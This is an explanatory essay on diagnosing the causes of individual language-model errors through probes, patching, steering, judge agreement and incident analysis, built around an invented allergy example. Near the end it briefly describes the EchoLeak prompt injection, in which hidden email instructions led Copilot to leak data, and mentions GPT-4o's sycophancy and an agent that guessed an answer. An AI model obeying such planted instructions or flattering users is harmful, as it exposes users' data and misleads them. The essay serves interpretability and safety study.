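Vo and colleagues began with 6,300 questions from PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 4,400 questions about plants and animals from iNaturalist. They removed yes/no and either/or questions, as well as any question that at least one model could answer from a blank white image. That left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The table gives the range across the four models and excludes the degraded images.

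| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At most 34.9% | At most 20.8% |
| Unknown entity | 9.2% to 22.7% | 6.4% to 26.4% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8% to 37.7% | 50.7% to 63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4% to 21.0% | 13.0% to 21.3% |

The tests behind these labels require the entity's name and the right answer, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The researchers therefore trained a probe for each decision to predict its result from the model's hidden states before it began to answer.

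They scored the probes by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, multiplied here by 100. The curve comes from ranking all the cases by the probe's score and moving down the list. At each point, precision is the share of cases so far that belong to the class of interest, and recall is the share of that class found so far. Random scoring gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the percentage of cases that belong to the class, so the chance level differs from one decision to the next.

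| Decision | Hidden states used by the best probe | PR-AUC | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong after recognition | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could score well by detecting image damage, without any information about whether the damage caused the failure. Every visual-evidence failure in the data involved an image with artificial blur, noise and compression, while the images of unknown entities had none. Adding damaged images of entities the model doesn't know would make the test harder and more informative.

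The score of 53.5 matters more for diagnosis. Having a fact but being unable to recall it is the outcome closest to a reliance failure, and the probes could hardly distinguish this from lacking the fact. The probe scored 50.8 when trained on PopVQA and tested on iNaturalist.

Two of the random scores don't fit the description of the data. The researchers say they balanced degraded images against unknown entities, which should give a random score near 50, not 31.4. Unknown facts made up at least 64% of the errors after recognition, but a random score of 49.8 implies an even split. The researchers may have sampled the test cases differently for each decision.

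Multiplying the four probes' outputs along the tree gave an average PR-AUC of 49.2 across the five outcomes, compared with 41.2 for a single classifier that predicted the outcome directly. Separate decisions worked better here, but the tree's structure may not be the reason. The separate probes could use image tokens for some decisions and the end of the prompt for others, while the single classifier used one configuration for all five outcomes.

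### Did the repairs confirm the diagnoses?

If a diagnosis is right, a repair aimed at that cause should work better than other repairs. Vo and colleagues used the tree's prediction to choose a repair and had GPT-5 carry it out. For a predicted visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 cleaned up the image. For an unknown entity, it supplied the name and a short description, and for an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the name. For an unknown fact, it supplied factual evidence, working from the question and the name the original model had given the entity. The original model then answered again.

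Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points, with Qwen3-VL going from 6.3% to 45.6% on iNaturalist. But GPT-5, a stronger model, had supplied facts, so part of the gain reflects GPT-5's knowledge. The researchers point out that the other repairs often produced 40% to 60% of the gain. That is a reasonable reply, although a description of a species can also contain the answer. Accuracy also rose even though the choice between looking up a fact and only naming the entity was often close to arbitrary, since it depended on the probe that scored 53.5.

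The published results compare accuracy only before and after the repairs. They don't include a run that gives every question the same help, or one that assigns the four kinds of help at random. If random assignment had also raised accuracy by 30 points, the diagnosis would have contributed very little.

Studies with such controls give mixed results. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) chose among three corrective prompts according to how a vision-language model's answer responded to edited inputs. Accuracy was 76.6% with no correction, 75.7% with one generic prompt for every question and 75.9% with the matched prompts. In some settings, the matched prompts made fewer right answers wrong than the generic prompt did. On questions about spatial relations, the generic prompt made 15.5% of Qwen3-VL's right answers wrong, compared with 2.7% for the matched prompts. But an investigator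 starts from an answer known to be wrong, so preserving right answers is not evidence for the diagnosis.

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled each AI agent failure, then tried repairs that matched the label and repairs that didn't. For execution errors, such as a failed spreadsheet operation, the matched repair was software that returned error messages to the agent and allowed retries. It succeeded in 33.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative that kept the same model. This is good evidence that the label carried information about the cause. For procedural errors, the matched repair had no clear advantage. Switching to a stronger model rescued the most failures of every type, but Jin and colleagues note that this replaces the agent instead of repairing it. GPT-5's factual help in the tree experiment is open to a similar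 objection.

The location of a fault matters as well as its type. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs by teams of agents. Intervening once at a step with visible symptoms repaired 20.15% of them, compared with 3.73% for a random step. The advice given at the suspicious step also described the symptom, which may explain part of the difference. In one case, a full rerun produced an accepted answer even though the original fault remained. The agents still hadn't found the weather data for a question about snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago, and guessed from general patterns.

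A correct diagnosis may not lead to the best repair. In an experiment on revising research ideas, *PRIME* (2026) found that the repair implied by the human diagnosis was not among the near-best repairs in 65.2% of cases. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repaired 22.1% of search agents' failures when its diagnosis matched a stronger model's label, and 10.5% when it didn't. The diagnosis may have helped, or clear-cut failures may be easier both to diagnose and to repair. A successful repair of a single error therefore supports a diagnosis only if repairs aimed at other causes fail.

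### The allergy error, test by test

Diagnosing the amoxicillin error requires a broader procedure than the tree, which doesn't cover reporting failures. Suppose the assistant replied, "Amoxicillin. The record lists no drug allergies." The results in this table are invented, and each count is out of 20 runs.

| Test | Invented result | Label if the investigator relied on this test |
|---|---|---|
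| Check the grader and the prompt | The allergy is current, and the full record reached the model | Genuine error |
| Rerun the original prompt | Amoxicillin in 18 | Not an unlucky draw |
| Delete the allergy | Amoxicillin in 19 | Perception or reliance failure |
| Move the allergy next to the question | Amoxicillin in 3 | Perception or reliance failure |
| Probe the allergy line on page one | Allergy detected | Reliance failure |
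| Patch the allergy line from another patient's run | Amoxicillin in 8 | Perception failure |
| Ask directly about allergies | Penicillin named in 19 | Misreport |

Checking the grader comes first because it takes little effort and can end the inquiry. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6-sol scored 13.6% on a set of questions, although 74.1% of its replies contained a right answer. Instructions written for another model had led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet, so searching its hidden states for lost information would have wasted time.

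The rerun shows whether the error is stable. Luan and colleagues found that only 68% of full reruns reproduced the same failure, even at a temperature of 0. If the assistant had recommended amoxicillin in 2 of 20 reruns, the investigator would need the original run's stored scores and random noise before going further.

Deleting the allergy makes no real difference, so the drug recommendation didn't depend on it. Moving it next to the question usually corrects the error, which shows that the model can connect amoxicillin with penicillin and act on the allergy. As a control, the investigator moves the name of the pharmacy instead, and the model still recommends amoxicillin in 18 runs.

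The investigator then applies a probe at a layer chosen in advance. The probe has already correctly rejected records that list penicillin only as a past prescription. It detects the allergy on page one but not at the last token of the prompt or just before the false claim about allergies, which points to a reliance failure.

For the patch, the investigator finds another patient's record that has the same allergy line in the same place and for which the model correctly avoided amoxicillin. Copying the hidden states of that line into the failed run reduces the amoxicillin count from 18 to 8. Copying the hidden states of the equivalent line from a patient with no allergies leaves the count at 18. If the failed run had already represented the allergy well, replacing that representation with another patient's should have had little effect. The patch therefore suggests a perception failure, which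 conflicts with the probe result.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies probing as evidence of association and patching as evidence from intervention. The patch is therefore better evidence of whether the states on page one affect the answer, though not of what they originally contained. The probe and patch results can both be right if the failed run represented the allergy too weakly for later layers to retrieve it from several pages away.

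The direct question helps settle the conflict. The investigator gives the model the same record in a fresh session and replaces the doctor's question with "Does this patient have any drug allergies?" Because the new question comes after the record, the hidden states on page one are the same as in the failed run, apart from rounding. The model names penicillin in 19 of 20 runs. Later layers could evidently use the page-one states, which counts against a complete perception failure.

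The same result contradicts the original claim that the record lists no allergies, so an investigator who ran only this test might suspect a misreport. The probe did not detect the allergy just before that claim, which makes an honest mistake more likely but doesn't prove one.

The best label for these results is a reliance failure with a weak representation as a probable contributing cause. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, allows for failures with more than one cause. It replays a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown" if it can't isolate one cause. Without that label, the system might train a model to work around a broken tool.

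### How the order of tests changes the label

If an investigator stopped at the first test that suggested a failure, the diagnosis from these results would depend on which test came first. The investigator would diagnose a reliance failure after starting with the probe, a perception failure after starting with the patch, and a reporting failure after starting with the direct question. Running every test avoids this problem only if the investigator also has a rule for resolving conflicts between the results.

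Some procedures choose a diagnosis by order of precedence. Jiao and colleagues first check whether the answer is right but badly formatted, then whether the agent found enough evidence, and then whether its search queries were sound. If a run contains several errors, the earliest one determines the label. *HPFA* (2026), a method for locating errors in written reasoning, defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement could lead to a right answer, and treats later repairable steps as consequences.

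In the earlier example of a model with two partial weaknesses, repairing either perception or reliance would have prevented the error. Investigators who blame the earliest repairable stage will call this a perception failure, while those who blame the latest will call it a reliance failure. Agreeing on one rule would make their labels consistent but add no evidence about the model. The diagnosis also depends on which replacements investigators allow. If a new first step may contain the answer, the first step will almost always count as the root cause.

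The attribution tree has a precedence rule too. A model that fails the recognition test gets the label "unknown entity", even if it would have known the fact had the question named the entity. Most errors after recognition were due to unknown facts, so the model would probably still have made many of the "unknown entity" errors if it had identified the entity correctly. The rule also applies whether or not the model answered correctly. A model that can't tell one guitarist from another might still answer "guitar" when asked which instrument the musician plays.

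### How errors in the tests add up

Suppose a diagnosis depends on three tests, each of which is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61%

of cases. With six such tests, the figure is 38%. In the attribution tree, "unknown entity" depends on two decisions and "unknown fact" on three, so at 85% per decision the path to the first would be right 72% of the time and the path to the second only 61%.

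Treating the tests' errors as independent is a convenient assumption. All three tests would be right 85% of the time if they always failed on the same cases, but only 55% of the time if no two ever failed on the same case. An early mistake can also prevent a later test from being run. If a model knows Tom Cruise but wrongly says yes to one distractor, the researchers never find out whether naming him would have corrected the answer.

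Tests may not isolate the causes they target either. Prakash and colleagues gave each answer three scores, for sensitivity to a damaged picture, confidence without the picture, and instability when they rechecked objects or relations. They then corrupted inputs in ways meant to affect one score most. The intended score moved most in 18 of 48 checks, barely more than the 16 expected by chance. The exception was damage to the picture, which moved the intended score most in 11 of 16 checks. People also find the task hard. When three annotators assigned causes to 200 answers, their agreement was 0.236 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

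Repeating a test of the same question in a different way has the opposite effect from lengthening the chain. If three independent tests of whether the model represented the allergy are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right in

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 94%

of cases. The tests must have different weaknesses, since three probes trained on the same records could all mistake a past prescription for an allergy. An investigator with time for one more test will often learn more by rechecking the most doubtful result than by trying to divide the cause more finely.

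## How often is the diagnosis of a single error right?

A test can be right about 90% of all errors and still be wrong about almost a third of the errors it flags. Suppose that reliance failures cause 20% of an assistant's errors. A test flags 90% of the reliance failures (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the other errors unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 errors, the results are:

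| | Reliance failure | Other cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Only 180 of the 260 flagged errors (69%) are reliance failures. Errors with other causes are four times as common as reliance failures, so a 10% false-alarm rate is enough to produce the other 80 flags. A negative result is much more reliable, since 720 of the 740 unflagged errors (97%) have another cause.

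The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

In this example, reliance failures cause 20% of errors, so the odds before the test are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A flag multiplies these odds by 9 to give 2.25, which means the flag is right 69% of the time. It would be right 90% of the time if reliance failures caused half of all errors, and 32% of the time if they caused 5%.

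An investigator therefore needs to know how common the cause is, and simply counting flags gives the wrong answer. In the example, the test flags 26% of errors although the true share is 20%. The investigator can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.26 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.20. But measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a set of errors whose causes are already known, and such sets are hard to come by.

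### Reading the cause of medical errors

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to identify the type of an error from a model's hidden states and then correct the error. Llama 3.1 8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, writing out its reasoning, and gave 34,532 wrong answers. Liu sorted most of them into three types. An error was "overthinking" if the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of its ten attempts. A "knowledge deficit" involves false medical facts, and a "reasoning chain break" combines mostly correct facts with faulty logic. These types don't match perception, reliance and reporting failures, but the study tests the same idea, that hidden states can reveal why an answer went wrong.

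A classifier that read the hidden state at the end of each reply identified the type of failure in 51.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It scored only 34.6% with shuffled labels, so the hidden state contained some information about the type.

Separating overthinking from the other two types seems easier, with an accuracy of 71.6%. But two-thirds of the errors in this test were of the other types, so a classifier that never detected overthinking would have scored 66.7%. Liu's classifier had a specificity of 90% but a sensitivity of only 34%. When it flagged an error as overthinking, it was right about 63% of the time:

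(1/3 × 0.34) / (1/3 × 0.34 + 2/3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.63

For a single error, an investigator could skip the classifier and run the question ten times, since that is how Liu defines overthinking.

The other two labels require judgement. Liu measured how consistently people and models applied them using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

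Two clinical students who labelled 500 errors separately had a kappa of 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With three equally common labels, that corresponds to agreement on about 74% of cases. The students also matched the automatic overthinking label 94% of the time, which is surprisingly high because that label depends on the model's nine other attempts, and Liu lists only one response among the materials the students received.

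Models agreed less, with a kappa of 0.30 when Claude Opus 4.6 relabelled 500 errors that Claude Haiku had assigned knowledge and reasoning labels. (The paper's limitations section attributes this figure to the students, but its appendix shows that it came from the models.) Opus agreed with 88.1% of Haiku's knowledge-deficit labels but only 44.1% of its reasoning-break labels. On another 100 errors, Opus and Claude Sonnet agreed 68.7% of the time with a kappa of 0.28, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. An error's label could therefore depend on which Claude model assigned it.

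Liu then tried to correct errors by steering, using 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength. None reliably raised accuracy on 1,273 test questions. A typical setting corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers but made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. The model had originally been right on 65.1% of the questions, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Correcting a single wrong answer by steering is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, because useless steering would have corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers. Even a direction that cut overall accuracy by 12.1 points corrected 28.2% of them.

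Liu also reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it. If that figure is right, the cases where the probe was most confident were no easier to correct. However, the paper doesn't explain how Liu calculated it, and the correlation would also be near zero if steering changed answers more or less at random.

### Does failed steering refute a diagnosis?

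Steering can fail because the model doesn't use the signal the probe found, or because the intervention is too crude. Some of Liu's results favour the second explanation. A small neural network, trained to adjust each hidden state differently, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. Removing the overthinking direction cut accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions in a smaller test had almost no effect on average. The overthinking direction therefore seems to overlap with something the model needs to answer, so pushing every hidden state along it does harm as well as good. The four methods that Basu and colleagues tried on missed hazards may have failed for similar reasons.

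In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, yet the model often made up an answer. They then steered the model using the difference between its average hidden states for invented and real names. This direction also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

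Directions taken from the weights that turn hidden states into words worked better. One direction favoured cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", and another favoured refusals. The two were nearly perpendicular, about 83° apart. Rotating the cautious direction 15° toward the refusal direction raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on 30 questions with plausible invented details. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

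An investigator who had tried only the first direction might have concluded that the model couldn't act on what it had recognised. The later success also has more than one explanation. A direction built from cautious words may push the model toward refusing, whatever it has recognised. The rotation may have added little, since on 20 easier questions the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18. But the researchers added the same direction for every question, and the model still answered nearly all the questions about real things, so something in its hidden states must have influenced which questions it refused.

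If the error is a reliance failure, we might expect steering to fail. Strengthening the representation of the allergy won't change the recommended drug if the later layers don't use that representation. If strengthening it does correct the answer, the original representation may have been too weak, which is closer to a perception failure.

A failed attempt at steering is strong evidence against a diagnosis only if steering usually works when the diagnosis is right. Suppose the investigator considers a diagnosis 50% likely. If steering corrects 90% of errors with that cause and 10% of others, a failure lowers the probability to 10%. If it corrects 35% of errors with that cause and 30% of others, a failure lowers it only to 48%. The investigator can't know these rates without trying the same method on errors whose cause is known.

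It also matters whether the intervention did what it was supposed to do. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) diagnoses failures in teams of AI agents by editing the instruction or plan suspected of causing the failure, then rerunning the team three times. It counts a diagnosis as refuted only if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs and still made little progress. If they didn't carry it out, the result is usually inconclusive. On three sets of tasks, 14% to 24% of the diagnoses were refuted and 29% to 67% were inconclusive. In one inconclusive case, the edit told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added one, the method could solve the task.

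The equivalent check for steering is whether it changed the activations in later layers. If the investigator strengthens the allergy signal at layer 15 and a probe finds no change at layer 20, an unchanged answer is weak evidence against the diagnosis.

### Agreement between judges

Many error labels come from people or models that read the output. In *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (2025), Xu, Xie and colleagues sorted errors into 15 types under six headings, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Their data contained 21,702 answers, of which 8,026 had errors. Three annotators labelled each answer, and their agreement was 0.832 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. A model trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.829, where 1 means it reproduced the labels perfectly.

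These are good results, but the annotators saw only the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. Types such as "truncation" and "incorrect answers" describe what is visibly wrong with an answer. If the assistant replied only "Amoxicillin", the error would probably count as an incorrect answer whether the model had failed to register the allergy, ignored it or named the wrong drug by a slip. Even perfect agreement on that label would be no evidence of which had happened.

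Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be on average. Claude Haiku and Opus disagreed on about 37% of the knowledge and reasoning labels in Liu's study. If each error has one correct label, at least one model was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average accuracy can't have exceeded about 81.5%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two judges who always agree may always be wrong.

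Unanimity among a panel of models is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the step that caused each of 1,496 failed agent runs. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs and split two to one for 346, and people settled the other 384. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified runs that at least four out of five judging methods got wrong when all five used the same underlying model.

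Discussion can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. For *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified the results of a method that traces a model's errors to parts of its input. They initially agreed on 71.4% of 21 instruction-following errors and 50.0% of 16 mathematics errors, and agreement rose to 88.2% after they discussed the categories. They may have cleared up misunderstandings or settled on a shared convention that was no more accurate.

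Even expert labels can be doubtful. In *Who&When*, a collection of failed runs from 127 agent systems, experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the runs and considered the expert label uncertain in 14. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been mistakes in the labels.

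*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several valid attributions. Three experts labelled 289 runs separately, and their choices of faulty step differed in up to about 60% of cases. One reason is that experts disagree about what the agents should have done. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code. The argument is convincing for a long run with many possible strategies. It applies less well to whether a hidden state represented the penicillin allergy, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of good prescribing.

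### Picking the explanation that looks best

An investigator who tests many explanations and reports the most impressive one will often be misled by chance. Suppose the assistant recommends amoxicillin in 70% of reruns, and the investigator tries 12 edits to the record that make no real difference, running the model ten times after each. For any one edit, there is a 4.7% chance that the model recommends amoxicillin in four or fewer of the ten runs, which would look like a large improvement. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 12 edits is 44%.

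The investigator can guard against this by retesting the best edit on ten new runs. An edit that makes no difference has a 4.7% chance of passing the retest. Testing irrelevant edits, such as changing the name of the pharmacy, also shows how large an improvement can arise by chance.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use both safeguards to look for patterns in large sets of errors. They compare error rates between questions that have a certain property, such as being long, and questions that don't. They then shuffle which questions are labeled as having the property, to see what differences arise by chance. Properties that stand out must pass another check on questions they had set aside.

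In simulations on data with no real patterns, using 41 candidate properties, the first stage of the procedure reported at least one false pattern 23.0% of the time, and the second stage reduced this to 8.5%. But the check is strict enough to miss real patterns too, so an explanation that fails it may still be true. In simulated audits of 150 or 160 questions, the procedure found a planted pattern about 80% of the time only when the two error rates differed by 36 or 37 percentage points. With a difference of 15 points, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

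Explanations in words are especially easy to fit to an error after the fact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many plausible stories can account for any behavior. "The model overlooked the allergy because the record was long" sounds reasonable, but so does "the model followed the hospital's guideline". The investigator should write down what each explanation predicts before running a test to distinguish them.

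### Circuits that change with the prompt

A circuit is the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that circuits are often too unstable for an investigator to save time by checking which part of a known circuit failed. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With faster estimates based on gradients, it often exceeded the mean.

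They also repeated the search for circuits on different samples of prompts, and measured how much any two circuits overlapped:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Across three models and three tasks, resampling the data gave an average J of 0.561, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799. If two circuits have 100 connections each, a J of 0.561 means they share about 72. The choice of method could matter even more. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.086.

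*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that the wording of a prompt can change which circuit a model uses. On a grammar task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over many prompts. Averaging may hide such differences, which could explain why paraphrasing had a smaller effect in Méloux and colleagues' earlier study.

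Patching gives an exact effect for a fixed prompt and a fixed contrasting prompt, as Méloux and colleagues point out, so a measurement on one prompt can be right even when results vary between prompts. Their results therefore count more against explaining the amoxicillin error with an average circuit than against patching the amoxicillin run itself.

Wu and colleagues also show that the usual way of scoring circuits causes some of the worst scores on individual prompts. This score divides the circuit's response to a change in the prompt by the full model's response. Like the share restored by a patch, it becomes unreliable in a reliance failure, because the full model hardly responds to the allergy.

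### Planting a known fault

The most direct way to measure the accuracy of a diagnosis is to cause an error deliberately and see whether a method can identify the cause. Researchers have done this with AI agents, but Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that planted errors can be too easy to recognise. In one benchmark, the developers caused agents' errors by adding an instruction at a single step. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's written reasoning separately. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent called ALFAgent. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of cases.

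Planting the error had left another clue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning after the error. The models had learned to rely on the missing reasoning, a side effect of how the developers planted the error.

A method that works on planted errors may therefore do much worse on natural ones. In another benchmark, a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B as it read the agents' transcripts located 77.8% of 108 planted errors but only 30.9% of 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this contrast, because all the coding errors were planted and most of the natural errors came from agentic tasks. Among the 68 failures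 in agentic tasks, the probe's accuracy was only 8.5 points higher on planted errors than on natural ones, compared with 46.9 points across all tasks, and a gap of 8.5 points is too small to measure reliably with so few cases.

These faults were mistakes in an agent's run, and the benchmarks don't record what happened inside the model when it made them. Other researchers compiled small programs into transformers, so the internal mechanism is known, but those programs were built to work correctly. Anthropic's geometry case, in which a wrong answer key had taught the model to answer 48, comes closer to a fault with a known cause, but it covers only one kind of fault. None of these researchers planted perception, reliance and reporting failures in the same model and tested whether an investigator could tell them apart.

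Such an experiment seems feasible. Researchers could start with records for which the model correctly recommends nitrofurantoin because of an allergy. To create a perception failure, they could replace the hidden states of the allergy line, from the first layer onward, with those from the record of a patient who has no allergy. For a reliance failure, they could leave those states intact but stop later positions from attending to them. For a reporting failure, they could let the model choose nitrofurantoin and then swap the scores of the two drugs at the output. Investigators would then diagnose every run, including some with two faults, without being told which faults had been introduced.

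The results would probably overstate how well the methods work on natural errors. Faults made by replacing hidden states are unusually clean, and patching is well suited to finding them because it also replaces hidden states. Training a model to neglect allergies would produce more natural errors, but the researchers would no longer know the internal cause, since the model might learn either to stop representing allergies or to stop using that representation.

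## Is such a diagnosis good enough for incident analysis?

Suppose the doctor follows the assistant's advice, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction and spends three days in hospital. The hospital now has to reconstruct what happened, identify the causes that contributed, and make a repeat less likely. A diagnosis such as "reliance failure" helps with all three, but it covers only the step from the prompt to the reply. The doctor also prescribed the drug without checking the patient's allergies, the pharmacy dispensed it, and the hospital's software had put the allergy several pages away from the question. A change at any of these points could have prevented the reaction.

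### The model is one link in a chain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Its framework is meant for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers, but most of it also fits an assistant that only gives advice.

System factors are the developer's choices, which stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's input and handles its output). Contextual factors are specific to one use. Examples are an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles its task. They are closest to the harm, and Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of system and contextual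 factors.

One system factor in the amoxicillin error might be training data with few long patient records. The allergy's position on page one might be a contextual factor, or equally a system factor if the scaffolding arranges the record. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise using whichever category helps find a repair.

Some incidents can be explained without evidence from inside the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had changed the system prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator with the old and new prompts could test that explanation by running the model with each.

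In other incidents, the evidence from one reply would be too narrow. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Probing one flattering reply might show that the model represented the user's opinion and followed it, but not which training changes caused the flattery.

### Where the three failures fit

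Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into four types. The table applies them to the amoxicillin case.

| Cognitive error | Amoxicillin example | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: the agent misses an input or gives it too little attention | It overlooks the allergy line | Perception failure, sometimes reliance failure |
| Understanding: the agent misses what an input means for the task | It takes penicillin for a past prescription, or doesn't connect it with amoxicillin | Perception failure or missing background knowledge |
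| Decision-making: the agent weighs its options badly or pursues the wrong goal | It registers the allergy and still chooses amoxicillin | Reliance failure, bad reasoning or misreport |
| Action execution: the agent carries out its decision wrongly | It chooses nitrofurantoin and writes the wrong letter | Slip |

The match is loose because Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as visible flaws in an agent's output or behavior and make no claim about what happens inside the model. An investigator could record an observation error whenever an assistant overlooks an allergy, even if a probe would have detected the allergy in the model's hidden states. The label is still useful for grouping similar incidents, as long as nobody reads it as evidence of a perception failure.

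Their case study has the same ambiguity. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They recommend examining the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences and its later patch.

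Those records could still leave the question open, because a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. But Microsoft fixed the exploit after researchers reported it, and a filter that removes hidden instructions from emails would help whichever explanation is correct.

### Pilots and radiologists

Aviation investigators also treat an individual's error as the end of a chain. Shappell and Wiegmann's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), published in 2000, has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the hospital's case, the unsafe act is the amoxicillin prescription. A precondition might be a record too long for a busy doctor to reread. Letting the assistant advise on prescriptions without a pharmacist's check would be unsafe supervision, and buying it without testing it on long records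 would be an organisational influence.

HFACS also divides unsafe acts into perceptual errors, decision errors, skill-based errors and deliberate violations. These roughly correspond to perception failures, reliance failures, slips and misreports. Accident investigators have to infer the type of act from recordings, physical evidence and what the crew remember.

Research on radiologists is a closer parallel because it tried to use measurements to separate the causes of individual misses. In the 1970s, Harold Kundel and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for small nodules. The researchers called a miss a search error if the radiologist never looked at the nodule, a recognition error if they looked at it only briefly, and a decision error if they looked at it for longer. The last category rested on the theory that the radiologist had registered the nodule and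 dismissed it.

Eye tracking is good evidence of where someone looked, and therefore of whether a different search pattern might have helped. But it can't show how they interpreted the nodule. Someone who looked at the spot for two seconds may have considered a nodule and rejected it, or may have been examining the rib that crossed it. Researchers also choose the boundary between a brief look and a long one. Attention weights in a model have a similar weakness.

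Investigators can replace a hidden state in an AI system and rerun the identical case. This is an important advantage over investigating a radiologist's error, because the radiologist can't repeat a first reading of the same X-ray.

### What to keep

An investigator can use this advantage only if someone kept the right records. Ezell and colleagues list the information that helps identify each group of causes, and the table below summarizes their list.

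| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompt, outside information, tool records | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning text, outputs, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings such as version, temperature and seed; access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

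The second row understates the value of the prompt. An investigator can't diagnose a perception failure without knowing whether and where the allergy appeared in the input. Ezell and colleagues do say that reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete inputs.

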